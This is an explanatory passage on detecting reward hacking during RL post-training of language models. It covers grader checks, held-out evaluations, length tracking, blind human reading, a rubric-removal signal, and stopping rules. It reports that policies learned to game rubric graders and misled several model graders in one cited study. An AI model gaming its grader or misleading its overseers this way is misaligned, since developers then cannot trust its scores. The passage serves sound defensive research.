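Before training, the developer collects several of the policy's answers to each of a few hundred questions and uses them to measure agreement, separation and repeatability. Some of the answers should be plainly wrong, whether the reward comes from a language model or a program. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026) reports that a program meant to test code never called the checking function for one benchmark, so it could pass code that did not work.

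The developer also chooses a checking grader from a different model family than the training grader, and records its score for the untrained policy. If that score is near the maximum, the developer needs harder questions, because there is little room to measure improvement. Fetanat reports that before training, two language-model graders accepted at least one of 32 attempts on more than 95% of coding problems. That left less than five points for improvement, and the gains they later measured, 0.2 to 1.4 points, were too small to interpret. On mathematics, where the starting scores were below 65%, five different scorers all measured gains of 28 to 33 points.

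During training, the developer saves the policy at regular intervals and has each saved version answer the same held-out questions. The checking grader marks those answers twice, once with the rubric to catch credit given wrongly and once without it to catch what the rubric omits. Saving the answers lets the developer rescore them later with another grader. Mahmoud and colleagues ran their checks every 25 steps, using 300 questions and three models. If each call covers a whole rubric, that comes to about 17,000 calls over a run, less than 2% of the calls that produced the reward, although each call to a frontier model costs more.

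Average answer length and the share of answers that reach the length limit are easy to record. An increase in length isn't always bad, since a better answer may need more room. If reward and length rise together, a short training run with a length penalty will show whether the score depends on the extra text.

People should read some answers at every check, without seeing the graders' verdicts. The most useful answers to read are those with the highest rewards, those on which the two graders disagree, and a few chosen at random. If a reader finds no serious fault in 60 random answers, the true rate of serious faults could still be as high as 5%. Human readers matter most when the graders agree, because a policy can mislead all of them, as it did the training grader, the reference grader and GPT-4.1 in the Meta and Yale study.

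Mahmoud and colleagues offer another signal, which requires a rubric for each task but no second grader. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to answer as if it could see the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the weak graders' rewards kept rising almost to the end. The gap doesn't measure anything that the rubric omits.

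It helps to decide in advance when to stop training, for example when the checking grader's score has fallen at two checks in a row while the reward was still rising. The developer then keeps the saved version that did best on the outside checks. This selects for whatever the checking grader scores highly, so the final test needs questions and a grader that were not used to choose the version. Developers can also test the procedure itself. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that plants a known bias in the grader before training, so researchers know what the checks should find.
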